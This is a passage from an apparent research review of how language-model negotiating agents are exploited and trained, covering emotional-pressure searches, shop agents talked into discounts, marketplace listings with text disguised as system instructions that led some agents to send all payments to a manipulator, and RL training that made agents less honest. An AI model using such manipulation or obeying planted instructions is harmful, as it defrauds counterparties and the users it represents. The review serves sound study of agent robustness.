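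The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When only the seller had a list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's fall is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain is too large to be, even though it came from information that only the seller had. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

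The language models had understood the lists, since they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning. But sellers tended to concede to the buyer's preferences without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from when the buyer gave way.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to state, before every offer, one thing they would concede and one thing they wanted in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

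The final price correlated far more strongly with the first price either side named than with how much each side cared about price. This is only a correlation, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also links the first offer to the final price. In its camera market, the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. An exploiter could therefore gain something just by making the first offer.

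### Pleas, insults and evolved moods

Emotional pressure can work too. Before training their Qwen3-30B buyer, Liu and colleagues tested it against sellers prompted to beg, to insult and threaten, or to refuse nearly every offer. The buyer's average reward was −0.02 against the begging seller, −0.16 against the insulting one and −0.37 against the stubborn one.

Testing models with feigned desperation goes back to NegotiationArena, a platform Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024. According to Shah and colleagues, behavioural cues raised an agent's payoff there by up to 20%.

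But anger can backfire. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports that angry buyers won large concessions from model sellers but almost never closed a deal. Happy buyers closed more deals, with concessions about a third as large. A study that measured only concessions would therefore overstate how well anger works.

The exploiter in these experiments had a fixed manner. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for sequences of buyer moods that worked, so its buyers are the closest equivalent here to the adversaries trained against KataGo. The sellers were unmodified copies of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the same three models played the buyers, giving nine pairings.

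An evolved buyer has seven possible moods: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Its policy is a table giving the probability of moving from each mood to each of the others. Before every message, a program draws the next mood from this table and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt. The search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a population of random policies.
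2. Each policy bargains with the seller and earns a score for the discount it wins, reduced if the negotiation takes many rounds.
3. The search keeps the best policies, and recombines and randomly alters others to make the next generation.
4. It repeats this, usually for five generations.

In all nine pairings, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers given no emotional instructions or one constant mood. In one set of runs, their average savings rose from 11% of the asking price after one generation to 42% after five, and every negotiation ended in a deal.

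Among the sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded to constant anger or disgust but not to sadness or fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to any constant mood, but like the others, it conceded more to the evolved buyers.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Long and colleagues tested the evolved policies on the same sellers they had evolved against, using only 20 product listings, so selection may have favoured some policies that were merely lucky. Savings as a percentage of the asking price also don't show how much of the surplus a seller lost. But the search controlled only the buyer's mood and the randomness of its replies, so an adversary that also optimised its offers and lies might win much more.

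### Contracts worse than no deal

In all of the house sales above, the seller did no worse than its limit. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often models agree to deals worse than their limit. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-chain problem. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The prompts gave the models the payoff formulas and told them to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

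Suppose the buyer orders 40 units when demand averages 40. The seller needs at least $1,200 to cover its costs. Demand will fall short of 40 about half the time, so with the spread of demand used in the study, the buyer should expect to sell about 36 units at $60 each, for about $2,160. A buyer that multiplies 40 by $60 gets $2,400 and might agree to pay $2,300. It would then lose about $140 on average.

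In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest tier of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the flagship models. In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue, and in the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs.

Two models made most of the bad deals, GPT-4o-mini at a rate of 36.2% and Qwen2.5-14B at 20.0%. They were the only models in the study that don't reason before they answer, but they were also the oldest, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The flagship models' perfect record shows that they can check a contract's profit when the formula is in the prompt, but nobody was trying to cheat them, and a hostile seller could make that check much harder.

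Liang and Xu also compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, where each side plays the best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as offers arrive. The seller can learn about demand from the quantities the buyer proposes or accepts. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

The models still reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus. But when Liang and Xu discounted payoffs for each round of delay, the models kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, since a round between two language models takes seconds.

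The models also failed to press their advantages. When delay cost the seller much more than the buyer, the buyer should have taken about 91% of the surplus but got only 71%. When delay cost the buyer more, it should have got about 13% but got 40%.

Avoiding losses is also a much lower standard than getting a good price. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max never accepted a loss-making contract and achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus, but as a seller it kept only about 9% of the surplus when bargaining with a copy of itself and 21% with Gemini 3 Pro.

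### Shops and marketplaces

Some of the same weaknesses have appeared outside simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with its partner Andon Labs, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked Claudius into providing numerous discount codes and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

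Claudius misjudged good offers as well as bad ones, so eagerness to trade alone doesn't explain its mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but so much had changed that the reason is unclear. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, shown Claudius what it had paid for its stock, and made it research prices before quoting them. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and this agent approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

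People who kept trying still found ways to fool Claudius. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested both versions of the setup, also found ways to get free goods.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. This growth shows commercial interest, but not that the agents have become harder to cheat.

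In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting the employees during the bargaining. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

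For the same item, Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Haiku rated their deals as fair as Opus users did, so an agent's owner may not realise that it bargains badly.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, some businesses tried to manipulate the AI agents shopping on customers' behalf. Their descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals, or text disguised as instructions from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and often sent all their payments to the manipulator after reading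 the disguised instructions.

Every model strongly preferred whichever business sent the first proposal, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Taking the first of several equally good offers costs nothing, so these rates don't show that the models lost money. But a business that knew about the preference could exploit it by answering quickly and charging more.

### Whether newer models resist better

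Newer and larger models seem better at avoiding crude mistakes, such as signing a loss-making contract or believing a fake award. The evidence that they avoid subtler mistakes is weaker. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still got less of the surplus when they knew more, and Sonnet 4.5 ignored fake credentials but in some cases always took the first proposal.

Instructions alone explain little of the improvement. Liang and Xu's nine models were all told to refuse losses, and only the weaker ones regularly broke that instruction. In *Project Deal*, users' instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on their agents' prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices those users set.

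Liang and Xu found that the cost of delay stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation that their experiment's design could explain in how the models split the surplus. But both agents saw these costs, so changing them altered the bargaining problem and not only how an agent approached it.

Added checks have worked better. Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times one of its most effective changes, and Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. A program that blocks every sale below cost would stop Claudius from giving away tungsten cubes, but it wouldn't stop a seller from accepting $1 above cost when the buyer would have paid $20 more.

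General training probably accounts for much of the difference between weak and strong models given identical prompts, but it may also make models easier to exploit. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made Claudius too willing to please its customers. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to make a model bargain harder, at least in GPT-5.2. When Liang and Xu gave that model more room to reason, it reached deals faster but split the surplus in much the same way.

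None of these agents had been trained on the results of its own negotiations. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Nobody had retrained the model on its losses, so those losses could influence it only through its notes and recent messages.

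## Reinforcement learning on bargaining results

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer on the results of its own negotiations. Claudius and the other agents that people talked into bad deals had no such training. The buyer, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, bargained over Amazon products with a frozen copy of the same model. They had up to six rounds, and neither side knew the other's limit. A program intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to profit from that mistake.

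### Rewarding a low price

When the two sides agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward depended on its budget B and the seller's cost C:

reward = (B − P) / |B − C|.

With a buyer's budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, a price of $35 saves the buyer $15 out of a possible $20, for a reward of 0.75. Paying the full $50 or walking away gives a reward of 0. For some products the budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal had a negative reward and the buyer did best to leave. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format ended the negotiation at once with a reward of −1.

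The designers thus taught the budget limit directly, but the reward contained no rule about how to open, when to concede or how to respond to a seller who begs. They also prompted the buyer to pay as little as possible and stay within its budget, but the prompt was the same before training, so it can't have caused the improvement.

Each of the 60 training iterations covered 64 products, with eight negotiations over each, and the algorithm reinforced the choices made in the better ones. Liu and colleagues describe four phases:

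1. In iterations 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open far below its budget instead of just under it, and it paid lower prices.
2. From 12 to 20, it opened so low that sellers often walked away. Conversations dragged on, the share ending in a deal hit its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising.
3. From 20 to 30, it opened a little higher and closed more deals.
4. From 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

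They attribute the last phase to persuasion because the conversations grew longer while the deal rate stayed steady. That is plausible, but the curves would look the same if the buyer had only learned which sequence of offers this seller accepts.

One example is the sale of a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then said that $56 was its maximum and paid it. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could go no higher. It bought the cologne at that price, which gave it 79% of the surplus instead of none.

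### Results against ordinary and hostile sellers

The buyer's average reward against the ordinary seller rose from 0.01 to 0.77 on 128 products it had not trained on. The share of negotiations in which it offered more than its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. Liu and colleagues also repeated their tests against sellers prompted to beg, insult or be unyielding, and against GPT-5.4 playing the seller without such instructions.

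The table gives each buyer's average reward and, in brackets, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning, was the best untrained buyer against the ordinary seller.

| Seller | Qwen3 before training | Qwen3 after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 (73%) | 0.77 (92%) | 0.40 (92%) |
| Begging | −0.02 (59%) | 0.70 (77%) | 0.38 (89%) |
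| Insulting | −0.16 (35%) | 0.50 (73%) | 0.13 or 0.23 (64%) |
| Unyielding | −0.37 (1%) | 0.12 (40%) | 0.00 or 0.03 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 (61%) | 0.41 (75%) | 0.18 (91%) |

Liu and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer did better on either.

Some of the improvement has little to do with bargaining. Before training, the buyer exceeded its budget in 37% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller, and the −1 penalties account for almost all of its score of −0.37. Of the 0.49 it gained against that seller, about 0.36 came from no longer exceeding its budget, which a simple budget check in code could also have achieved. Against the begging seller, fewer budget violations account for only about 0.08 of the 0.71 gain, so most of that gain came from better prices and more deals.

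The trained buyer also lost deals that a softer one would have made. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, it failed to agree in a quarter of negotiations, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 as buyer. It still earned more than twice GPT-5.4's reward because its prices were so much lower. This works well for an owner who can easily buy elsewhere, but one who badly needs the item might prefer GPT-5.4, which pays more but gets the item more often.

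### When outcome training makes an agent softer

Training on results doesn't always produce a tough bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the gains in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from foolishly accepting.

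Another approach is to tell a model how well it is bargaining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* scores a buyer with a formula fitted to the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations:

score = 1.01 × share of surplus + 0.88 × price movement + 1.10 × match.

Price movement is the discount the buyer won, divided by the gap between the seller's opening price and the seller's cost. Match is how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. Putting this score into the prompt as guidance raised its average across six recent models from 1.58 to 1.75 when they bargained over single products with a DeepSeek seller. The deal rate hardly changed, so the models must have got better prices. In one example, a buyer guessed that the seller's cost was $400 and calculated what a price of $450 would be worth. This calculation is useful, but it isn't learned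 resistance, because the prompt supplied the procedure.

The same study also fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to imitate negotiations that people had preferred, with no reward for the model's own results. Its score for single products barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. When several products were on offer, the score rose from 0.99 to 1.46, mostly because the model closed 93% of deals instead of 65%.

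The score is a poor measure of resistance in any case, because the formula gives so much credit for buying the right item. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $500, and a seller with a cost of $400 opens at $550. If the buyer gets exactly the item it wanted for $500, it captures none of the surplus but scores 1.40.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Liu and colleagues' buyer clearly learned to lose less to the seller it trained against. Its results against GPT-5.4 suggest that the skill transfers to at least one stronger opponent. Two later studies found that such transfer can be fragile.

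*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues' work as an example of training against a fixed counterpart, and measures how much worse an agent trained this way can do against a different one. Its agents divided books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. One agent trained against a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the two reached agreement, the agent got 76% of what all the items were worth to it. When it reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it got 32%, and its agreement rate fell from 90% to 60%. DeepSeek is a stronger negotiator, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because an agent trained against DeepSeek got 61% from it.

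Agents trained on a fixed counterpart also did badly with copies of themselves. They reached agreement in 46% to 56% of negotiations, compared with 86% to 90% with their training partners. One would expect this if each agent had learned to wait for the other to give way. Some of the failures may be formatting errors rather than failures to agree on terms, since Wang and colleagues counted a negotiation as failed if an agent repeatedly broke the required format.

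*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. The sellers bargained over contracts with seven to ten terms against two GPT models, and were then tested against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Most of the trained sellers improved against the new buyers. But one version of the smallest model, trained with much larger updates, did far better against Terra than against Claude, with a gap more than twice as large as for any other version of that model. It had apparently learned something that worked mainly on GPT models. On used-car sales, a type of contract absent from training, only two of eight trained sellers showed a clear gain.

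None of these three studies froze the trained agent and optimised a new opponent to beat it. The hostile sellers in Liu and colleagues' tests were the same Qwen model playing a character that did not adapt to what worked. Training a real adversary would take little more than keeping the buyer fixed and letting the seller learn.

In the cologne sale, the seller said it could not go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The buyer offered $25, was refused, and then paid exactly $30. One transcript proves little, but a seller rewarded for high prices could learn to state a higher false minimum. Go programs trained against one attack kept losing to new variants of it, so success against a few prompted characters is weak evidence that an agent will resist new tactics.

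Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to sell groceries to a buyer played by a fixed copy of the same model. The seller's reward was its share of the surplus. With the more aggressive of two training algorithms, the average price rose above the most the buyer should have paid, and the buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63% to −3%. A natural next experiment would be to match that seller against a buyer trained to resist.

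Nobody has shown that these agents resist other kinds of exploitation, either. Begging and insults are still ways of pressing for a better price, and Liu and colleagues' buyer never faced a Dutch book or a money pump.

### Seeing through the seller or holding out

A buyer might refuse to pay more when a seller begs, either because it recognises the seller's story as a tactic or because it ignores all stories. Both lead to a low price in training, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

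A test with an honest seller can distinguish a buyer that recognises manipulation from one that only holds out for a lower price. Suppose a buyer has a budget of $50 and meets two sellers who both say they can't go below $45. One paid $44 and has an invoice to prove it, while the other paid $30 and has an invoice with an obvious inconsistency. A buyer that recognises manipulation should agree to about $45 with the first seller and hold out against the second. A buyer that only holds out would treat them alike and lose the deal with the honest seller. The experimenter could also remove the messages and leave only the prices, or replace the buyer with a script that makes the same offers. If the results stayed the same, the buyer's understanding of what the seller says could not explain much of them.

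Liu and colleagues' trained buyer has evidently learned when to concede, at least with sellers that run on Qwen. Pure stubbornness doesn't explain its results well. The buyer went through a stubborn phase in training and earned less as a result, and after training it closed 40% of deals with the unyielding seller, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A fixed schedule of offers can also do very badly. In the MERIT study, a scripted buyer that steadily raised its offers from half of its budget to all of it closed only 36% of single-product deals with the DeepSeek seller, while models choosing their own offers closed 96%.

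There is less sign that the trained buyer learned to judge what sellers tell it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, and the price fell by 45% of the surplus in the setting it trained on. They tested its judgment directly by having GPT-5.2 rate how readily each agent believed unsupported claims, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer was slightly more credulous after training, by 0.11 points. The increase recurred in about ten training runs.

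That change is small, and the scale may be unreliable, since a second model, GLM 5.2, agreed only loosely with GPT-5.2 about credulity. Still, if training had taught the buyer to recognise false claims, its credulity should have fallen, and it didn't. The buyer seems to have improved what it says in the conversation, but not how well it judges what the seller says.

The experiment without messages gave mixed evidence about how the buyers bargained. A buyer trained with one algorithm paid an average price that was 22% of the surplus below an even split when the two sides could talk, but just 1% below when they could only exchange offers. For a buyer trained with the other algorithm, removing the messages made no difference in the same setting. The first buyer apparently relied on its messages, and the second on its offers.

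### Tougher and less honest

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness), with 1 for misleading statements and 2 for withholding information without lying. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored about 2 when it knew more than the other side. Training it as a buyer lowered the score by about 0.35, and training it as a seller lowered it by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the algorithm. The score also dropped for goods costing up to $10,000, although the training had covered only cheap groceries.

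The honesty ratings are more reliable than the credulity ratings. GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked sixteen experiments by honesty almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The exact scores are less reliable. When one of the researchers rated 20 conversations by hand, GPT-5.2 gave the same score only 27% of the time and was usually more lenient.

The reward counted only the price, so whenever a false claim brought a better price, training made similar claims more likely. Liu and colleagues didn't measure honesty, but their buyer also made a false claim, saying that $30 was the most it could pay when its budget was $56.

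That sort of bluff is common in human bargaining, and many people would forgive it. It also doesn't take special training, since the untrained GPT and Claude models in the same study scored only between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. The worry is that the reward doesn't distinguish a harmless bluff from a serious fraud. An owner who wants an agent that others can't exploit may end up with one that exploits others, as happened with the buyers who paid more than their limit.

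Toughness may not require dishonesty. An experimenter knows both sides' limits, so a program could check claims about them and subtract reward for false ones. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liao and others that added this kind of penalty to an older bargaining system to suppress lying. A useful follow-up would measure how much of the price advantage remains under the penalty.

### Training both sides

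Training exploiters and their targets together does not necessarily teach the targets to defend themselves. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, because the model improved two to three times as much as a seller as it did as a buyer. More negotiations also failed. With one algorithm, in the setting where only the buyer knew both sides' price limits, the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realised together fell from 90% to 83%, as the seller gained 15 percentage points and the buyer lost 22.

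Wang and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate network for each role, with its own reward, and had it play some games against earlier versions of its opponent. These agents reached agreement with unfamiliar models in 93% to 98% of negotiations over the books, hats and balls, compared with at most 88% for agents of the same size trained against a fixed counterpart. Their share of the value in each agreement was about the same, so they had mainly learned to avoid deadlock. In a telephone sales task where both roles shared a reward, the two networks developed conventions that raised their joint score, but the seller then did badly with other customers.

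Whether tougher bargaining wastes value also depends on which issues are being negotiated. If price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the total value can fall only when deals fail. Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts had many terms, so trading one term for another could raise the total. With small training updates, the two largest sellers took about 90% of their gains from the buyer. With updates three times as large, they took only about half of their gains from the buyer, and the total value of the deals rose.

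## Threats and take-it-or-leave-it offers

A buyer that holds out for a lower price usually gets its reward in the same negotiation, because most sellers eventually come down. But an agent that refuses a threat or a truly final offer loses something immediately and benefits only later, when other parties make fewer such threats and offers. If training rewards each encounter as a separate episode, the learning algorithm never credits the refusal with that later benefit.

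### The ultimatum game

Economists study the simplest case with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything.

Suppose the sum is 10 units and the smallest possible offer is 1. The responder earns 1 by accepting that offer and 0 by refusing it, so a responder rewarded round by round learns to accept. A proposer who learns this offers 1 and keeps 9. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame-perfect equilibrium because each player's plan is the best available at every point in the game, even at points that play never reaches.

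Other equilibria exist. If the responder refuses anything below 5, the proposer does best to offer 5, and the responder then loses nothing by planning to refuse lower offers. People behave more like this. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that in experiments across many cultures, typical offers were 40% to 50%, and about half of responders refused offers below 20%.

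When both sides are learning, the result depends on who learns first. Suppose all responders accept 5 out of 10, but some refuse 1. Offering 1 then earns proposers more than offering 5 only if more than five in nine responders accept it. If fewer do, proposers learn to stop making low offers, and responders then have almost no chance to learn that they earn less by refusing them.

### Refusals that survive because they cost little

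Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated this race in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, using a sum of 40 units. Each proposer had an offer and each responder had a minimum it would accept, and strategies that earned more than average became more common. A small share of players were noisy, meaning they misread the game and chose at random. The table shows where the usual offer settled when 1% of proposers were noisy and all strategies were equally common at the start.

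| Noisy responders | Usual offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

Noisy proposers keep making low offers, which penalise the responders who refuse them, while noise among responders keeps producing new refusers. Refusals therefore survive if responders are noisy enough compared with proposers. Gale and colleagues expect this condition to be common, because a responder facing tiny offers has little at stake and little reason to pay attention. When they made noise depend on the stakes, the usual offer was 9 in all 16 settings they tried.

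The final offer also depends on where learning starts. It stayed above 20% of the sum when offers and minimums both began at 20% or more, but offers generally ended at 1 when every responder began by accepting 1. Learning preserved some responders' existing willingness to refuse, and an agent that starts out accepting everything would not acquire it this way.

An experiment that stops too early could also be misleading. Offers quickly settled at 7 or 9 in every noise setting, but in some settings they later fell to 1. Gale and colleagues warn against taking the figure of 9 seriously, and they expect random shocks to lead to the subgame-perfect outcome in the very long run.

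### Repetition, reputation and groups

An agent can also learn from experience to refuse if its reward covers enough of the future. Suppose the same proposer offers 1 unit every round, and the responder has a discount factor of 0.9, so that a unit in the next round counts as 0.9 now. Accepting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If the proposer gives way after n refusals and offers 5 from then on, refusing is worth 50 × 0.9ⁿ. Refusing is therefore better if the proposer gives way after at most 15 refusals. With a discount factor of 0.1, accepting is better even if the proposer would give way after one refusal.

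*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in two agents that learned only from reward. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. They took turns as proposer, could offer or demand 30%, 50% or 80% of the sum, and remembered what both had done in the previous round. Equal splits became dominant when the agents valued future rewards highly and revised their estimates slowly. Agents that gave little weight to future rewards or revised their estimates quickly usually offered and accepted 30%.

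The agents first learned to reach deals. A responder receiving 30% then sometimes tried demanding half. If the proposer raised its offer, the pair settled on equal splits. Otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 30%. The temptation to refuse also depended on how low the offer was. About 80% of choices were fair when the low offer was 25%, but only about half were when it was 45%.

Nobody programmed these agents to refuse, and they had no people to imitate, so their resistance was learned. But each agent had the same partner for 100 million rounds, and that partner was learning to avoid refusals. If the proposer had never adjusted, the responder would have learned to give in.

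When reputations are visible, refusing an offer can also benefit an agent in later encounters with strangers. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) describes a result by Nowak and colleagues from 2000, in which agents that accept low offers become known for it and then receive more of them. It also raises the objection that if everyone offers and accepts 1 unit out of 10, a player who takes each role equally often still averages 5, so reputation alone gives no reason to prefer a generous norm. This objection is weaker for an agent that only receives threats, because it has no turns in the other role to make up for its losses.

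Fair offers may not require reputation if a refusal doesn't end the bargaining. In *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), fair offers evolved without it when players chose with some randomness and could keep bargaining after a refusal.

Selection between groups could also favour refusal. Suppose two companies each deploy a thousand copies of an agent, and proposers can tell which company an agent belongs to. One company's copies accept 1 unit, and the other's refuse anything below 5. Proposers learn to offer 1 to the first group and 5 to the second. A copy in the second group that accepts a stray offer of 1 gains a unit but encourages more low offers to the others. Rewarding each copy separately therefore favours giving in, while comparing the groups' total earnings favours refusal. *Effects of empathy on the evolution of fairness in group-structured populations*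 (2019) lists population structure and reputation among the conditions that researchers have studied in evolutionary models. These models don't show that developers' usual training methods select agents in this way.

### Language models that refuse as people do

Language models refuse low offers too, though probably for a different reason. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models reject such offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. So in this game, telling a model to follow a simple decision theory makes it easier to exploit. The studies' results vary with the model and the prompt.

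*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced an emotion in each model before an ultimatum game, offered it less than half of various sums, and asked for a one-word answer. Most models refused more often when the emotion was sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests that the models' training data describe these effects, since the game is widely studied. Imitation of human behavior explains the pattern better than learning from reward does, because the induced emotion doesn't change what a model earns by refusing.

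A direct test would be to train a model using its winnings from single rounds as the reward. If the refusals come from imitation, they should fade, because each one lowers the reward. Neither paper describes such a test.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Playing repeatedly doesn't protect an agent from an opponent with a fixed plan. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved this for a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

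An extortion strategy guarantees that the extortioner's average gain above 1 point is a fixed multiple of the victim's. With a multiple of 3, the relation is

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

One strategy that enforces it depends only on the previous round. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extortioner did, 7/26 if only the victim did, and 0 if both defected.

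If the victim always cooperates, the long-run share c of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates satisfies c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c is 7/11. The victim gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91 per round. The extortioner gets 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, for an average of about 3.73.

| Victim's behaviour | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
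|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half of the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that follows its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate more and more, since full cooperation earns it 1.91 rather than 1. In Press and Dyson's simulations, every learner ended up cooperating fully, but they did not prove that this always happens. Remembering more of the past doesn't help the victim, because the equation holds whatever strategy it uses.

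The victim can do better only if the extortioner might change its plan. Defecting is then like refusing an ultimatum, because the victim hurts both players now in the hope of a fairer deal later. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the victim gains nothing by resisting.

Extortioners do badly against each other, because both end up with 1 point per round. Their prospects improve when they and their victims belong to separate populations, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). This resembles the position of a buying agent that learns from every deal while the sellers it meets keep the same strategy. (A cleverer opponent could change its play to steer the agent's learning.)

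### People who resisted and people who gave in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds of the game against computer programs. They weren't told what they were playing against. Half faced extortioners and half faced generous programs, which let the students earn at least as much as the programs did. Against either kind, students would have earned the most money by cooperating fully.

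Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. A third of the students paired with extortionate programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Against the harsher extortionate program, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. The extortionate programs earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs did.

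More than half of the students said a concern for equality had affected their decisions. They may also have had too little time to find the most profitable response. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* by varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer.

Students who knew they were playing a computer, and who played 500 rounds, learned to give in. Their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for a generous program. Cooperation with extortioners showed no significant upward trend in the other three conditions, including the one in which students played 500 rounds without being told their opponent was a computer.

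People who knew they faced a machine thus learned from experience to give in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a computer. Another possible reason is that punishment might change a human opponent's behavior but probably won't change a program's.

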